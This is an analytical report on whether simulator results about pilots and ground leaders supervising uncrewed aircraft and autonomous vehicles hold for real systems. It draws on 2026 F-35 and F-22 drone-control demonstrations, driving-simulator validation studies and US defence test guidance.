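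The test pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising such software. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the machine, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the pilot can spare. Simulation could supply some of these probabilities, but a 2% failure rate in clear simulated weather would be a poor guide to a task in cloud with a weak radio link.

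### F-35 pilots with tablets

On 6 January 2026, the U.S. Navy announced a demonstration in which F-35 pilots used touch-screen tablets to control several simulated uncrewed jets while fighting simulated enemies (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy uses Joint Simulation Environment to develop F-35, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*).

The pilots were in the Joint Simulation Environment, a facility that Navy engineers built in Maryland. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics in Joint Simulation* describes cockpit simulators surrounded by domed displays. As a pilot flies, software calculates where the aircraft goes and what its sensors would detect, then updates the cockpit and the view outside. Several pilots can fight in the same virtual battle. The facility has operated since 2021 and is part of the Navy's TOPGUN course for fighter instructors, according to The Aviationist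 (2026).

The Navy used simulation because its own uncrewed jet was still at the concept-design stage. Simulation also helps protect secrets. According to FlightGlobal, if an F-35 uses its most sensitive systems in the open air, a foreign power may record the signals and work out what the aircraft can do. Pilots can use those systems freely in an indoor simulator.

The Navy says that pilots can also fly more sorties there in a week than on open-air ranges in a year. This would let experimenters repeat a battle with a different display or a different number of uncrewed jets, which would be very expensive in the air.

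The facility may reproduce an F-35 closely because engineers can copy the real aircraft. There was no finished Navy drone, so somebody had to decide how fast the simulated one would turn, what it would detect and how well it would interpret orders. The Navy did not say in its account whether a script, a hidden person or real control software flew the simulated jets. If the jets followed every order perfectly, the pilots had an easier job than they would have with aircraft that sometimes misinterpreted orders.

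The Navy called the event a tactical demonstration and said it showed how simulation can help develop tactics. It did not publish the number of pilots or uncrewed jets, or any figures for workload, mistakes or mission success. The announcement is therefore evidence that pilots could control several simulated jets from a tablet, but not of how well they did it.

### Two aircraft or eight

Proposals for the number of uncrewed jets per pilot have gone as high as eight. Early on, the Air Force aimed for as many as five, according to TWZ's *New Details On The Secretive Air Force Plan For Teaming Fighter Pilots*. The current plan pairs two with each fighter, although testing suggests that pilots may manage more, according to Military Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen, BAE bets on new* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-35 Lightning II* reports that in October 2024 Lockheed Martin,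 which makes the F-35, announced investments in technology to help one F-35 control eight.

Two is a plan for equipping the force, and five and eight were goals, so none of these is a measured limit. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said testing and simulations had shown that one fighter could control more drones than the service had thought. The Air Force keeps the number secret, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many pilots took part, what they had to do or how often they failed.

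A simple calculation shows what the number depends on. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out". Suppose each order takes the pilot *I* seconds, the aircraft can then work alone for *N* seconds, and the pilot can give a share *a* of his or her time to uncrewed aircraft. The largest number the pilot can keep busy is about

n = a × (N + I) / I.

In a hypothetical case, giving an aircraft an order takes 10 seconds, and the aircraft can then work alone for another 50. A person with nothing else to do could handle six aircraft, and a pilot who spends half the time flying and fighting could handle three. Doubling the time each aircraft can work alone would raise the pilot's limit to five, and so would an interface that halved the time needed to give an order. Improving the interface can therefore sometimes increase the number of aircraft a pilot can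 handle as much as improving the autonomy software.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes the aircraft never need the pilot at the same time. In the same example, each aircraft needs the pilot for one sixth of the time. If these periods occurred at random, two or more aircraft would need the pilot at once about 3% of the time with two aircraft, 20% with five and 40% with eight. In combat they would not occur at random, because one enemy missile launch could make every aircraft need the pilot within seconds.

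Kunkel also said that the larger numbers were possible with less sophisticated autonomy, which seems to contradict the formula. The larger numbers may be possible because the jets have simpler jobs. A jet that only carries extra missiles and stays near the fighter needs few orders, while one that searches for hidden radars could need many. The number of aircraft per pilot is therefore hard to interpret unless the source also describes what the aircraft are doing.

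Limits on radio use also affect how many uncrewed jets a pilot can direct. The F-22, which the Air Force intends to pair with uncrewed jets first, limits its transmissions to avoid detection. If its pilot can send orders only every few minutes, each uncrewed jet has to operate without new orders for that long. A simulation with a perfect radio link would leave out this problem and might overestimate the number of jets.

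### Winning does not mean the pilot is coping

In the strongest public claim for the simulations, Kendall said that pilots with uncrewed jets were heavily beating pilots without them and losing no crewed fighters, C4ISRNET reported. He gave no figures, and he is not an independent judge, because as secretary he had set the long-term goal of about 1,000 such aircraft.

Even if he is right, the result may come mostly from having more aircraft. Imagine two teams of four fighters with six missiles each. If one team also gets eight uncrewed jets with two missiles each, it has 40 missiles against 24, and the other team faces three times as many targets. The larger team might win even if its pilots used the jets badly. Experimenters could make the comparison fairer by giving the other team enough extra crewed fighters to match the missile count, or by spending the same amount of money on both teams,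 though these two comparisons would measure different things.

A pilot can also be overloaded and still succeed in the mission. Suppose a pilot with four uncrewed jets answers 90% of their requests in time, and a pilot with eight answers only 60%. If each jet makes one request, the first pilot answers 3.6 in time on average and misses 0.4, while the second answers 4.8 and misses 3.2. The second pilot may well destroy more enemies, but if one of the missed requests was a warning that two friendly aircraft were on a collision course, the better mission score would not justify choosing eight jets.

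A study of how many uncrewed jets one pilot can command would have every pilot fly similar missions with one, two, four and eight jets, in varying order. Researchers would record how long each request waited, how well the pilots flew their own aircraft, and how hard they found the work. In some missions, at least one jet should fail without warning. Otherwise the study would probably overestimate how many jets a pilot can command, because real jets are not always reliable.

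### What pilots want on the screen

One finding about displays from the simulations resembles the Army's experience with ground robots. In MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said pilots at first wanted every piece of information and control over everything the uncrewed jet did. As they became more comfortable, he said, they decided they did not need to see much of that information. Cantwell's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* connects this change with repeated practice in virtual environments.

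A designer who asked pilots on their first day what they wanted to see would therefore build a crowded display. Asking on their last day is also risky. By then, pilots may want less information because they have learned which details never affect a decision, or because they have stopped checking a simulated jet that never made a serious mistake. In the second case, the designer might remove the one symbol that would have revealed a failure. Experimenters could tell which explanation is right by introducing a fault late in training and seeing whether experienced pilots still notice it.

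The problem of too much information remains unsolved, according to Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports his warning to a simulation conference on 1 December 2026 that the service could end up "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. Cropsey wants commanding the uncrewed jets to be as simple as using a phone, although pilots would have to do it while flying.

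Companies disagree about how well pilots can control uncrewed aircraft with a tablet. Lockheed Martin says its tests showed that a tablet is a workable way to control several of them from an F-35 or F-22, according to TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated*. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* reports that a General Atomics vice president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. The admission is slightly more persuasive because the company has an interest in making its drones look easy to command. Tablets can also be a problem for Army helicopter crews. Their aviation commander, Major General Cain Baker, says that several in one cockpit overload them, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple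 Sensors*.

BAE Systems has proposed putting the information on the pilot's visor instead. In July 2026 it showed a prototype helmet with head tracking and directional sound. The company says the helmet would filter the data and let pilots keep their eyes outside the cockpit. The Military Times report is based on the company's description, not on a trial. A simulator would be a good place to compare the helmet with a tablet, using the same uncrewed jets and enemy.

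One part of that comparison has to be tested in a real aircraft. In a hard turn, a pilot's arm can weigh several times its normal weight, so small buttons are hard to touch. A cockpit on the ground cannot reproduce this for long. The Wingman crews had a milder version of the problem when they used a touchscreen in a moving Humvee.

### What was real in each event

The demonstrations in 2026 combined real and simulated parts in different ways.

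| Event | Pilot | Uncrewed aircraft | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy demonstration, announced in January | In a simulated F-35 | Several, simulated | Simulated |
| F-35 demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base | In an F-35 on the ground | One real MQ-20 | Not described |
| February flight at Edwards | Flying an F-22 | One real MQ-20 | Simulated |
| Early October flight | Flying an F-22 | One real YFQ-44A | Simulated combat tasks |
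| 26 October flight | Role not described | Several real, number not given | Not described |
| Emerald Flag, December | Flying crewed fighters, as planned | Four real ones sent | No results by 3 December |

In the F-35 demonstration, a pilot in the cockpit on the ground used a tablet to command an airborne MQ-20, the General Atomics drone that stood in for the newer jets. The flight lasted three and a half hours. Airforce Technology's report relies largely on the account of Autonodyne, which makes the tablet software. The event tested whether an order could travel from the tablet, over a long-distance radio link, to the drone's autonomy software. It could not test whether the pilot could give orders while flying.

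F-22 pilots have commanded an MQ-20 in the air at least twice. In October 2025 a pilot used a tablet to control one over Nevada, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. The second flight, in February 2026, added simulated enemies. SlashGear reports that the pilot used a more seamless interface instead of the tablet on this flight, but that is doubtful because the interface was Autonodyne's Bashi, which Airforce Technology describes as a tablet in the F-35 demonstration.

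The newer uncrewed jets flew alongside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but the fighters did not control them, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. A crewed fighter first controlled one in early October, when an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

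Shield AI later said that its Hivemind software had carried out the F-22 pilot's orders. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that the company also claimed a second success, in which several uncrewed jets flew in formation and practised tactics against distant aircraft. That flight took place on 26 October. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, relaying Defense News, reports that the company did not say how many aircraft took part or which types.

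If the claim is right, the formation flight could matter more to pilots than another flight with a single jet. A pilot who can give one order to a group of four has one thing to supervise for much of the mission, so the number of orders matters more than the number of aircraft. This advantage would disappear if the group had to split up or one jet had a fault. Experimenters could test this in a simulator by damaging one jet and measuring how long the pilot takes to notice.

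Some other milestones provide no evidence about command. Singsit (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that a YFQ-42 launched a missile from its internal bay in December. This tested the aircraft and its weapon, and the result would be just as useful if an operator on the ground gave all the orders.

The newest event is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida and the uncrewed jets' first large exercise with crewed fighters. On 3 December 2026 the Air Force confirmed that the jets had left Nevada for it, and flight trackers showed two of each type. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the unit developing tactics for the jets. He expected a small event that would check basic things, such as whether the radio and the button for marking a target work. He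 also hoped that pilots would begin to trust the aircraft.

### Comparing the simulator with the flights

None of these accounts compares simulator and flight results on pilots' workload, mistakes or mission success, though the services may have made such comparisons in secret. In the flights where the number of uncrewed jets under a pilot's command is known, each pilot commanded only one, so these flights cannot confirm what the Navy's pilots did with several.

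The Air Force says it has checked some models against flights. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a real but inert missile at a target that existed only in software. General Dale White, who manages major weapons programmes for the Pentagon, said the shot let engineers validate their digital integration models with actual data, Stassis reported. Those models concern how the aircraft and weapon work together, so even a perfect match would not show whether a pilot can keep track of four such aircraft.

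Some data on operators may exist. The Air Force's operational test centre observed an exercise with the uncrewed jets at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, also in July. The centre's commander said test teams could use such exercises to collect data for fielding decisions. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes the exercise but gives no measurements.

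Comparing simulation with flight is becoming more practical. The Navy says versions of the Joint Simulation Environment are under development at Edwards, where much of the test flying takes place, and at Nellis Air Force Base, home of Bartlett's unit. Officials have also planned training there for F-22 pilots, according to GovCIO Media's *Joint Navy-Air Force Simulator Expanding Digital Fighter Jet Training*. If pilots flew the same mission with one uncrewed jet in both the simulator and the air, researchers could compare how long each order took, how often pilots repeated an order and how they rated the workload.

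Comparing order times in the simulator and in flight would directly test Cropsey's description of the virtual world as a seamless extension of the real one. If an order took 8 seconds in the simulator and 16 in a real F-22, the calculated number of uncrewed aircraft a pilot could direct would fall from three to about two. The simulator results could still correctly show which display was quicker.

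The enemy's behaviour would need separate attention because most of these flights also simulate the enemy. An error in that behaviour could appear both in the simulator and in the air, and the two results would then agree even though both were wrong about combat.

Software updates could also spoil the comparison. Kendall recalled a flight in an F-16 modified to use artificial intelligence. He said engineers could run a million simulations afterward and adjust the software overnight for another flight the next day. Shield AI expects the Air Force to update its uncrewed jets just as quickly. A pilot might learn in the simulator that the jet always turns left to avoid a missile, then find the next day that an update has made it turn right. Researchers would have to use the same software version in the simulator and in flight, and squadrons would need a way to tell pilots how the aircraft's behavior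 had changed since they last flew with it.

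## When a simulated result holds for the built system

A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same numbers as the real system. It has relative validity if it shows the same effect, such as one display being quicker than another, even if the numbers differ.

*Beyond Basics* outlines a way to test a driving simulator for absolute and relative validity. People drive on the road and in the simulator, sober and drunk. If their simulator scores match their road scores, the simulator has absolute validity for that measure. If the scores differ but alcohol changes them in a similar way in both places, it has relative validity. An interface designer could run the same test with two displays in place of the sober and drunk conditions.

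Researchers often say the scores match if they find no statistically significant difference. By this standard, small studies like Patton's are more likely to conclude that scores match, because they often miss real differences. An equivalence test is safer.

### Evidence from driving simulators

Few researchers have had the same people do the same task with a simulated robot and a real one, but road-safety researchers have often made this comparison with cars. *Systematic review driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 of these comparisons. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them, and its results were not valid in a third.

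A simulator can reproduce road results well on one measure and badly on another. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* tested two doses of THC, the main active substance in cannabis. The table shows how much the car's sideways position varied and how long drivers took to react when the car ahead changed speed.

| Average result | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
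|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving on the road (cm) | 19.58 | 20.99 | 22.05 |
| Weaving in the simulator (cm) | 20.27 | 21.13 | 23.27 |
| Reaction delay on the road (seconds) | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Reaction delay in the simulator (seconds) | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

Weaving in the simulator was within about 1.2 centimetres of weaving on the road at every dose, and it increased with the dose in both settings. Reactions were significantly faster in the simulator (p = 0.03). Drivers reacted most slowly after 10 mg on the road but after 20 mg in the simulator. That reversal could easily be chance (p = 0.40), because only about 11 drivers seem to have contributed to this comparison. Researchers would still have little reason to rely on the simulator to find out which dose slows reactions more.

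A simulator that measures average effects well may not show which individuals will perform well. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* compared thirty experienced drivers' scores in two simulators with an expert assessor's judgement of their driving in a road test. The two simulators gave largely similar results, and harder scenarios had the expected effects, but the drivers' simulator scores had little relation to the assessor's judgement. With thirty drivers, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest link. Still, agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that either matches the road. Drivers' scores in one scenario were also only weakly related to their scores in another, so a simulator validated for one task may not be valid for another.

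*Simulator Validity* concludes from a review of earlier work that behaviour in driving simulators approximates behaviour on the road but does not match it exactly. *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* considers relative validity sufficient for many purposes. *The Drives for Driving Simulation*, a review of reviews, finds a shortage of data on absolute validity and on whether people get similar scores when they repeat a test. A score that changes from one day to the next for no clear reason can't be a good guide to a person's driving.

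Results from driving simulators are only a rough guide to simulations of autonomous systems. Driving simulators have an advantage because engineers can copy an existing car and participants already know how to drive. But driving depends on sensations of movement that are hard to reproduce, which a leader reading a message on a tablet hardly needs. Simulated results for reading a display may therefore carry over to the built system better than those for steering.

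### How the assumed reliability picks the display

Consider an invented example. A robotic vehicle sends its leader reports, some of them wrong. Display A shows only the report, which the leader reads in 5 seconds and always accepts. Display B also shows the evidence. It takes 12 seconds to read, but the leader catches 80% of the errors. Each missed error costs 60 seconds, perhaps because somebody has to go back and look again. If *e* is the share of reports that are wrong, the average times per report are

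A = 5 + 60e

B = 12 + 0.2 × 60e = 12 + 12e.

| Reliability of the machine | Display A | Display B | Better display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.0 seconds | 12.6 seconds | A |
| 90% | 11.0 seconds | 13.2 seconds | A |
| 85% | 14.0 seconds | 13.8 seconds | B, barely |
| 80% | 17.0 seconds | 14.4 seconds | B |

The displays tie when the machine is right about 85% of the time, an error rate of 7/48, or 14.6%. An experimenter who scripts a machine that is right 95% of the time will recommend A, and one who scripts 80% will recommend B. They may both have run careful experiments with plenty of participants, but they disagree because they made different guesses about how reliable the unbuilt machine will be.

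A simulator can rank the displays correctly on every separate measure and still lead to the wrong choice. If reading takes twice as long in a moving vehicle, A takes 10 seconds and B takes 24. A is still quicker to read and B is still better for catching errors, as in the simulator. But with a machine that is right 80% of the time, the total is now 22.0 seconds per report for A and 26.4 for B, so A is the better display. Relative validity is enough to show that B slows readers down and helps them catch errors, but the designer needs roughly the right numbers to decide whether catching more errors is worth the extra time.

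The comparison also assumes that a missed error wastes one minute. If it wastes ten, the displays perform equally well at a reliability of about 98.5%, and B is better for all but the most reliable machines. If a missed error could kill someone, the designer should count missed errors separately instead of converting them into seconds.

### What an early simulation leaves out

An experimenter can choose a value for the error rate but cannot script a failure they have not imagined. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of a vehicle that has learned to stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red, because stop signs are red. An experimenter listing likely faults would probably not think of this, so leaders in the simulator would never have to work out why their vehicle had stopped beside a red barn.

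Scripts may also spread errors too evenly across vehicles. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If four vehicles each fail in 5% of missions, all four fail together in one mission out of 160,000 when the failures are independent, but in one out of 20 when a shared fault causes every failure. A display that helps a leader recover one lost vehicle may be of little use when all four are lost.

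A simulated result may not hold for the built system if the simulated sensors work better than the real ones. *Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Army tests self-driving trucks in a virtual world built with a commercial game engine. The trucks detect obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Rain, fog, snow and dust scatter the light, but game engines model these particles poorly, so simulated lidar usually performs better in bad weather than real lidar does. A leader who practises with it may learn to trust the real truck too much in fog.

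No simulator can put its users in real danger, but *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* lists fear of adverse events as part of a simulator's fidelity. Fear might make a leader check every report, which would favor display B, or it might make the leader rush, which would favor display A. Without evidence from dangerous work, a designer does not know in which direction the simulated result is wrong.

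Most experiments also leave out long-term use, because they last only hours or days. After months with a machine that is usually right, the leader using display B may stop checking the evidence properly. If the leader caught 30% of errors instead of 80%, B would average 20.4 seconds per report at 80% reliability, and A would be better at 17.0. People also find new uses for equipment. According to the Department of Defense, engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Similarly, an interface designed for watching a road may work poorly for the vehicle's next job.

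Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017) point out in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* that adversaries can also adapt, by watching how an autonomous system behaves and planning responses that statistical testing would not uncover. For example, Bergin and colleagues found that a simulated truck stopped briefly when it lost all radio data from the vehicle it was following. Stopping may be the safe response, but an enemy who noticed it could use a jammer to stop a convoy at an ambush. Human opponents in a simulation may discover such a trick if they have time to study the machine, but they can find a weakness in the real machine only if the simulated one shares it.

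### Thirty runs without a failure

Even a long series of successful runs can be weak evidence of safety. If a machine fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it completes 30 independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.095. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 30 runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 10%. A machine that fails in 2% of runs would complete all 30 without a failure more than half the time.

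Testers need 299 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. Sparrow and colleagues report that analysts of systems containing explosives typically have to show that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million. Nobody can run that many tests, so they combine analysis with other evidence in a written argument that the system is safe.

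The calculation also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the missions the machine will face. A vehicle that never fails in clear weather and always fails in fog will succeed in all 30 runs if they are simulated in clear weather. But if 20% of its real missions take place in fog, its failure rate will be 20%, twice the limit that the 30 runs appeared to establish.

Repeating a simulated run may add no information. Hobbs and colleagues, who tested spacecraft software in stages, note that a trained neural network typically gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Thirty identical runs with such a network amount to one test. People's reactions do vary, but three runs by each of ten leaders provide less information than one run by each of thirty, because someone who misses an alert once is more likely to miss it again.

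Testers cannot cover every condition. The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system may face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, obstacles, friendly forces and threats. Thirty conditions, each present or absent, already give more than a billion combinations.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) mentions combinatorial testing, in which testers choose combinations of conditions to systematically cover the interactions between them. With thirty such conditions, eight well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings, for example fog with a working radio and fog with a broken one. These runs would reveal a fault that always appears when two particular conditions occur together, but they could miss one that needs three conditions or appears only occasionally.

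### Changing the assumptions and adding faults

When an experiment assumes how reliable the machine will be, the simplest remedy is to repeat it with several reliability values. In the invented example, this would show that one display works better below about 85% reliability and the other above it. Engineers would then only have to estimate whether the finished machine will be above or below that figure, which is easier than predicting its exact reliability. If they can't tell, the designer can keep both displays until there is a prototype.

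Studying how people respond to a machine's errors is harder when the machine is as reliable as engineers hope. If it is right 99% of the time, a leader has to read about 2,000 reports to see 20 errors, which takes nearly seven hours at 12 seconds per report. The experimenter could make errors more common, but people who find an error every few minutes may stay more alert than users of the real machine would. Changing the error rate also does not change the kind of error, and twenty mistakes scattered through a day are a different problem from twenty in a row when fog arrives.

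Experimenters can also add faults. Bergin and colleagues can make the simulated trucks lose brake pressure, delay or delete their radio messages, and disrupt a chosen share of their lidar readings. They can set a fault to occur when a certain event happens, or at a fixed time so that every test is the same. With a person at the display, the same tools could show whether a leader notices that a truck has stopped receiving messages, and how quickly.

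Scheidt and colleagues add faults to real drones in flight. Their system supported CODE, a DARPA programme to develop drones that cooperate when an enemy jams their communications or satellite navigation. When a drone flies near a simulated jammer, an onboard program blocks incoming messages before the drone's own software reads them. It can also add a growing error to the drone's estimate of its position. The aircraft and its decisions are real, but the faults are only as realistic as the model that generates them. In this version, a simple calculation based mainly on distance determined whether the drone lost satellite navigation.

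Fault injection works well for degraded sensors and radio links, because engineers know these will occur. It helps less with faults that nobody has listed, though search software can find some of them. Hobbs and colleagues used adaptive stress testing, which searches for conditions under which a controller fails. This method may find a combination of events that no engineer had considered, but only if the simulation can produce those events.

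### Replacing simulated parts with real ones

As a project advances, engineers can replace the script with the machine's real software and then add real hardware. Hobbs and colleagues did this with a neural network that decides where a small satellite should point. They ran thousands of tests with textbook physics, ten with the software on the satellite's type of processor, and eight that also included real control hardware. They then tested the network in orbit.

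The tests on the processor revealed an error in how the pointing commands were calculated and showed that the software was sending them too often for the satellite to settle between turns. Correcting such faults changes how a machine behaves, so an interface team should repeat at least its most important comparisons when real software replaces the script.

The ground tests closely matched the flight. Most of the time, the simulated satellites pointed within five degrees of the real one, and the largest differences came just after big turns. But the team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position, which nobody could have known precisely enough in advance. Hobbs and colleagues consider ground tests most useful for showing trends and the likely range of results. A satellite is also a favourable case because it doesn't encounter mud, traffic or an enemy.

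Engineers can also connect a real machine to a simulation. In one test, Bergin and colleagues placed a military truck on a treadmill for vehicles while a person drove a simulated lead truck. They switched off the real truck's sensors and fed it data from the simulation. When a virtual deer appeared, the real truck stopped. This tested the truck's software and brakes together, but it could not show whether the real lidar would have detected a deer.

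When an interface study uses real software, two leaders may face different events because they gave different orders, which makes displays harder to compare. Researchers can keep a script to compare displays and add sessions with real software to see whether the script left out behaviour that confuses people.

Comparing the simulation with live tests is the best check on all these steps, and it can begin before the final machine exists. The guidebook recommends moving from simulated aircraft to cheap drones, then to a modified fighter, and finally to the intended aircraft. At each stage, an interface team could have the same people use the same displays in the simulator and with the stand-in aircraft. If people take 12 seconds with display B in the simulator but 24 in a moving vehicle, the team can correct its figures while the design is still easy to change. The team also has to find out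 whether a mismatch comes from the people, the machine or the surroundings, as the two studies that compared simulation with real robots showed.

Live tests share some of the simulator's limits. A few weeks on a range cannot reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 missions or how people will use the machine after a year. Safety rules make the tests less dangerous than real missions, and colleagues usually play the enemy. Comparing results at each stage can therefore correct the simulator's reading times, sensor models and radio delays, but it does much less to answer the objections about rare failures, long use and a determined opponent.

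Cost is the main reason to rely on simulation where it works. Bergin and colleagues estimate that 2.5 hours of simulation, at a fiftieth of the cost, would have revealed what live tests of an earlier system took eight to ten weeks to discover, though they still consider live testing necessary. The estimate comes from people who helped build the simulation. It also concerns trucks without a leader at a display, so it may not apply to an interface study.

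### What US test guidance accepts

US guidance treats simulation as a supplement to live testing. The Department of Defense manual that took effect in December 2024 covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. The manual allows testers to complement live data with simulation and recommends simulation for rare or dangerous conditions. The 2025 guidebook gives similar advice for testing during development. According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, guidebooks explain how to do what manuals require.

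The guidebook recommends that the government own the simulators it uses for testing, so that evaluations are independent of the developer. It also advises running the machine's actual software when practical, checking models against physical tests, and updating them as the machine changes. It warns that relying too much on simulation may lead to surprises in the field. One passage says that simulation offers a way to address "all operational conditions and edge cases", but this is hard to reconcile with the guidebook's own estimate of billions or trillions of combinations, so its more cautious advice is more reliable.

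The most useful part of the manual for interface designers is its list of what to evaluate about the user. Testers have to examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should work. They also have to check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. An experimenter can prepare for this early by simulating such events.

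The guidebook acknowledges that the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. The manual's list of measures describes workload as how much work the system can handle, whereas the NASA questionnaire measures the demand on a person. Elsewhere, though, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

The guidebook does not cover decision aids that take no physical action, which would exclude a tool like RAID, the software that estimated enemy positions for a commander. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it would not yet cover software like the satellite's neural network, which learned that way.

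In both documents, testing continues after a system enters service. The guidebook recommends monitoring systems and continuing to test them after the armed forces have accepted them, because many serious failures are very rare and complete testing beforehand is often impossible. Interface designers could use the monitoring records to find out whether experienced users still check the evidence behind a report.

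### Approving a simulator for a stated use

The manual requires verification, validation and accreditation for simulations that support operational testing. Verification means checking that programmers built the model they intended. Validation means checking that the model matches reality closely enough for its purpose. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the model for a stated use, so approval for one use does not automatically cover another.

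For the truck simulation, engineers first modelled each lidar sensor from its maker's specifications and checked that the model behaved as the data sheet described. They then compared the model with laboratory tests. Finally, they tested the real sensor outdoors in clear weather, then in rain, fog, snow and dust, and adjusted the model to fit the results. The outdoor tests were necessary because manufacturers rarely state how much a given amount of rain or fog weakens a sensor's performance. An update to the sensor's software can require further adjustments.

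People may behave unrealistically in a simulator even when its sensor model is accurate. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For environments that mix live and simulated parts, the manual tells testers to focus accreditation on how faithfully the environment represents the system's performance and surroundings. It also calls for appropriate planning for human users, but that passage does not specifically require testers to compare users' behaviour in the simulator with their behaviour in the field. A simulator could therefore model terrain, sensors and radios accurately while leaders read its displays twice as fast as they would in a moving vehicle.

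An interface team can close this gap by asking a narrow question. It might ask whether to choose display A or display B for a leader in a parked vehicle, in daylight, with a machine that is right between 80% and 95% of the time. The team would check that the simulated machine makes errors at the intended rate. It would then have some leaders use both displays in a real parked vehicle, with scripted reports, and see whether their reading times and the share of errors they catch match the simulator's figures. If the army later wants leaders to use the display on the move, the team has to repeat these measurements in a moving vehicle.
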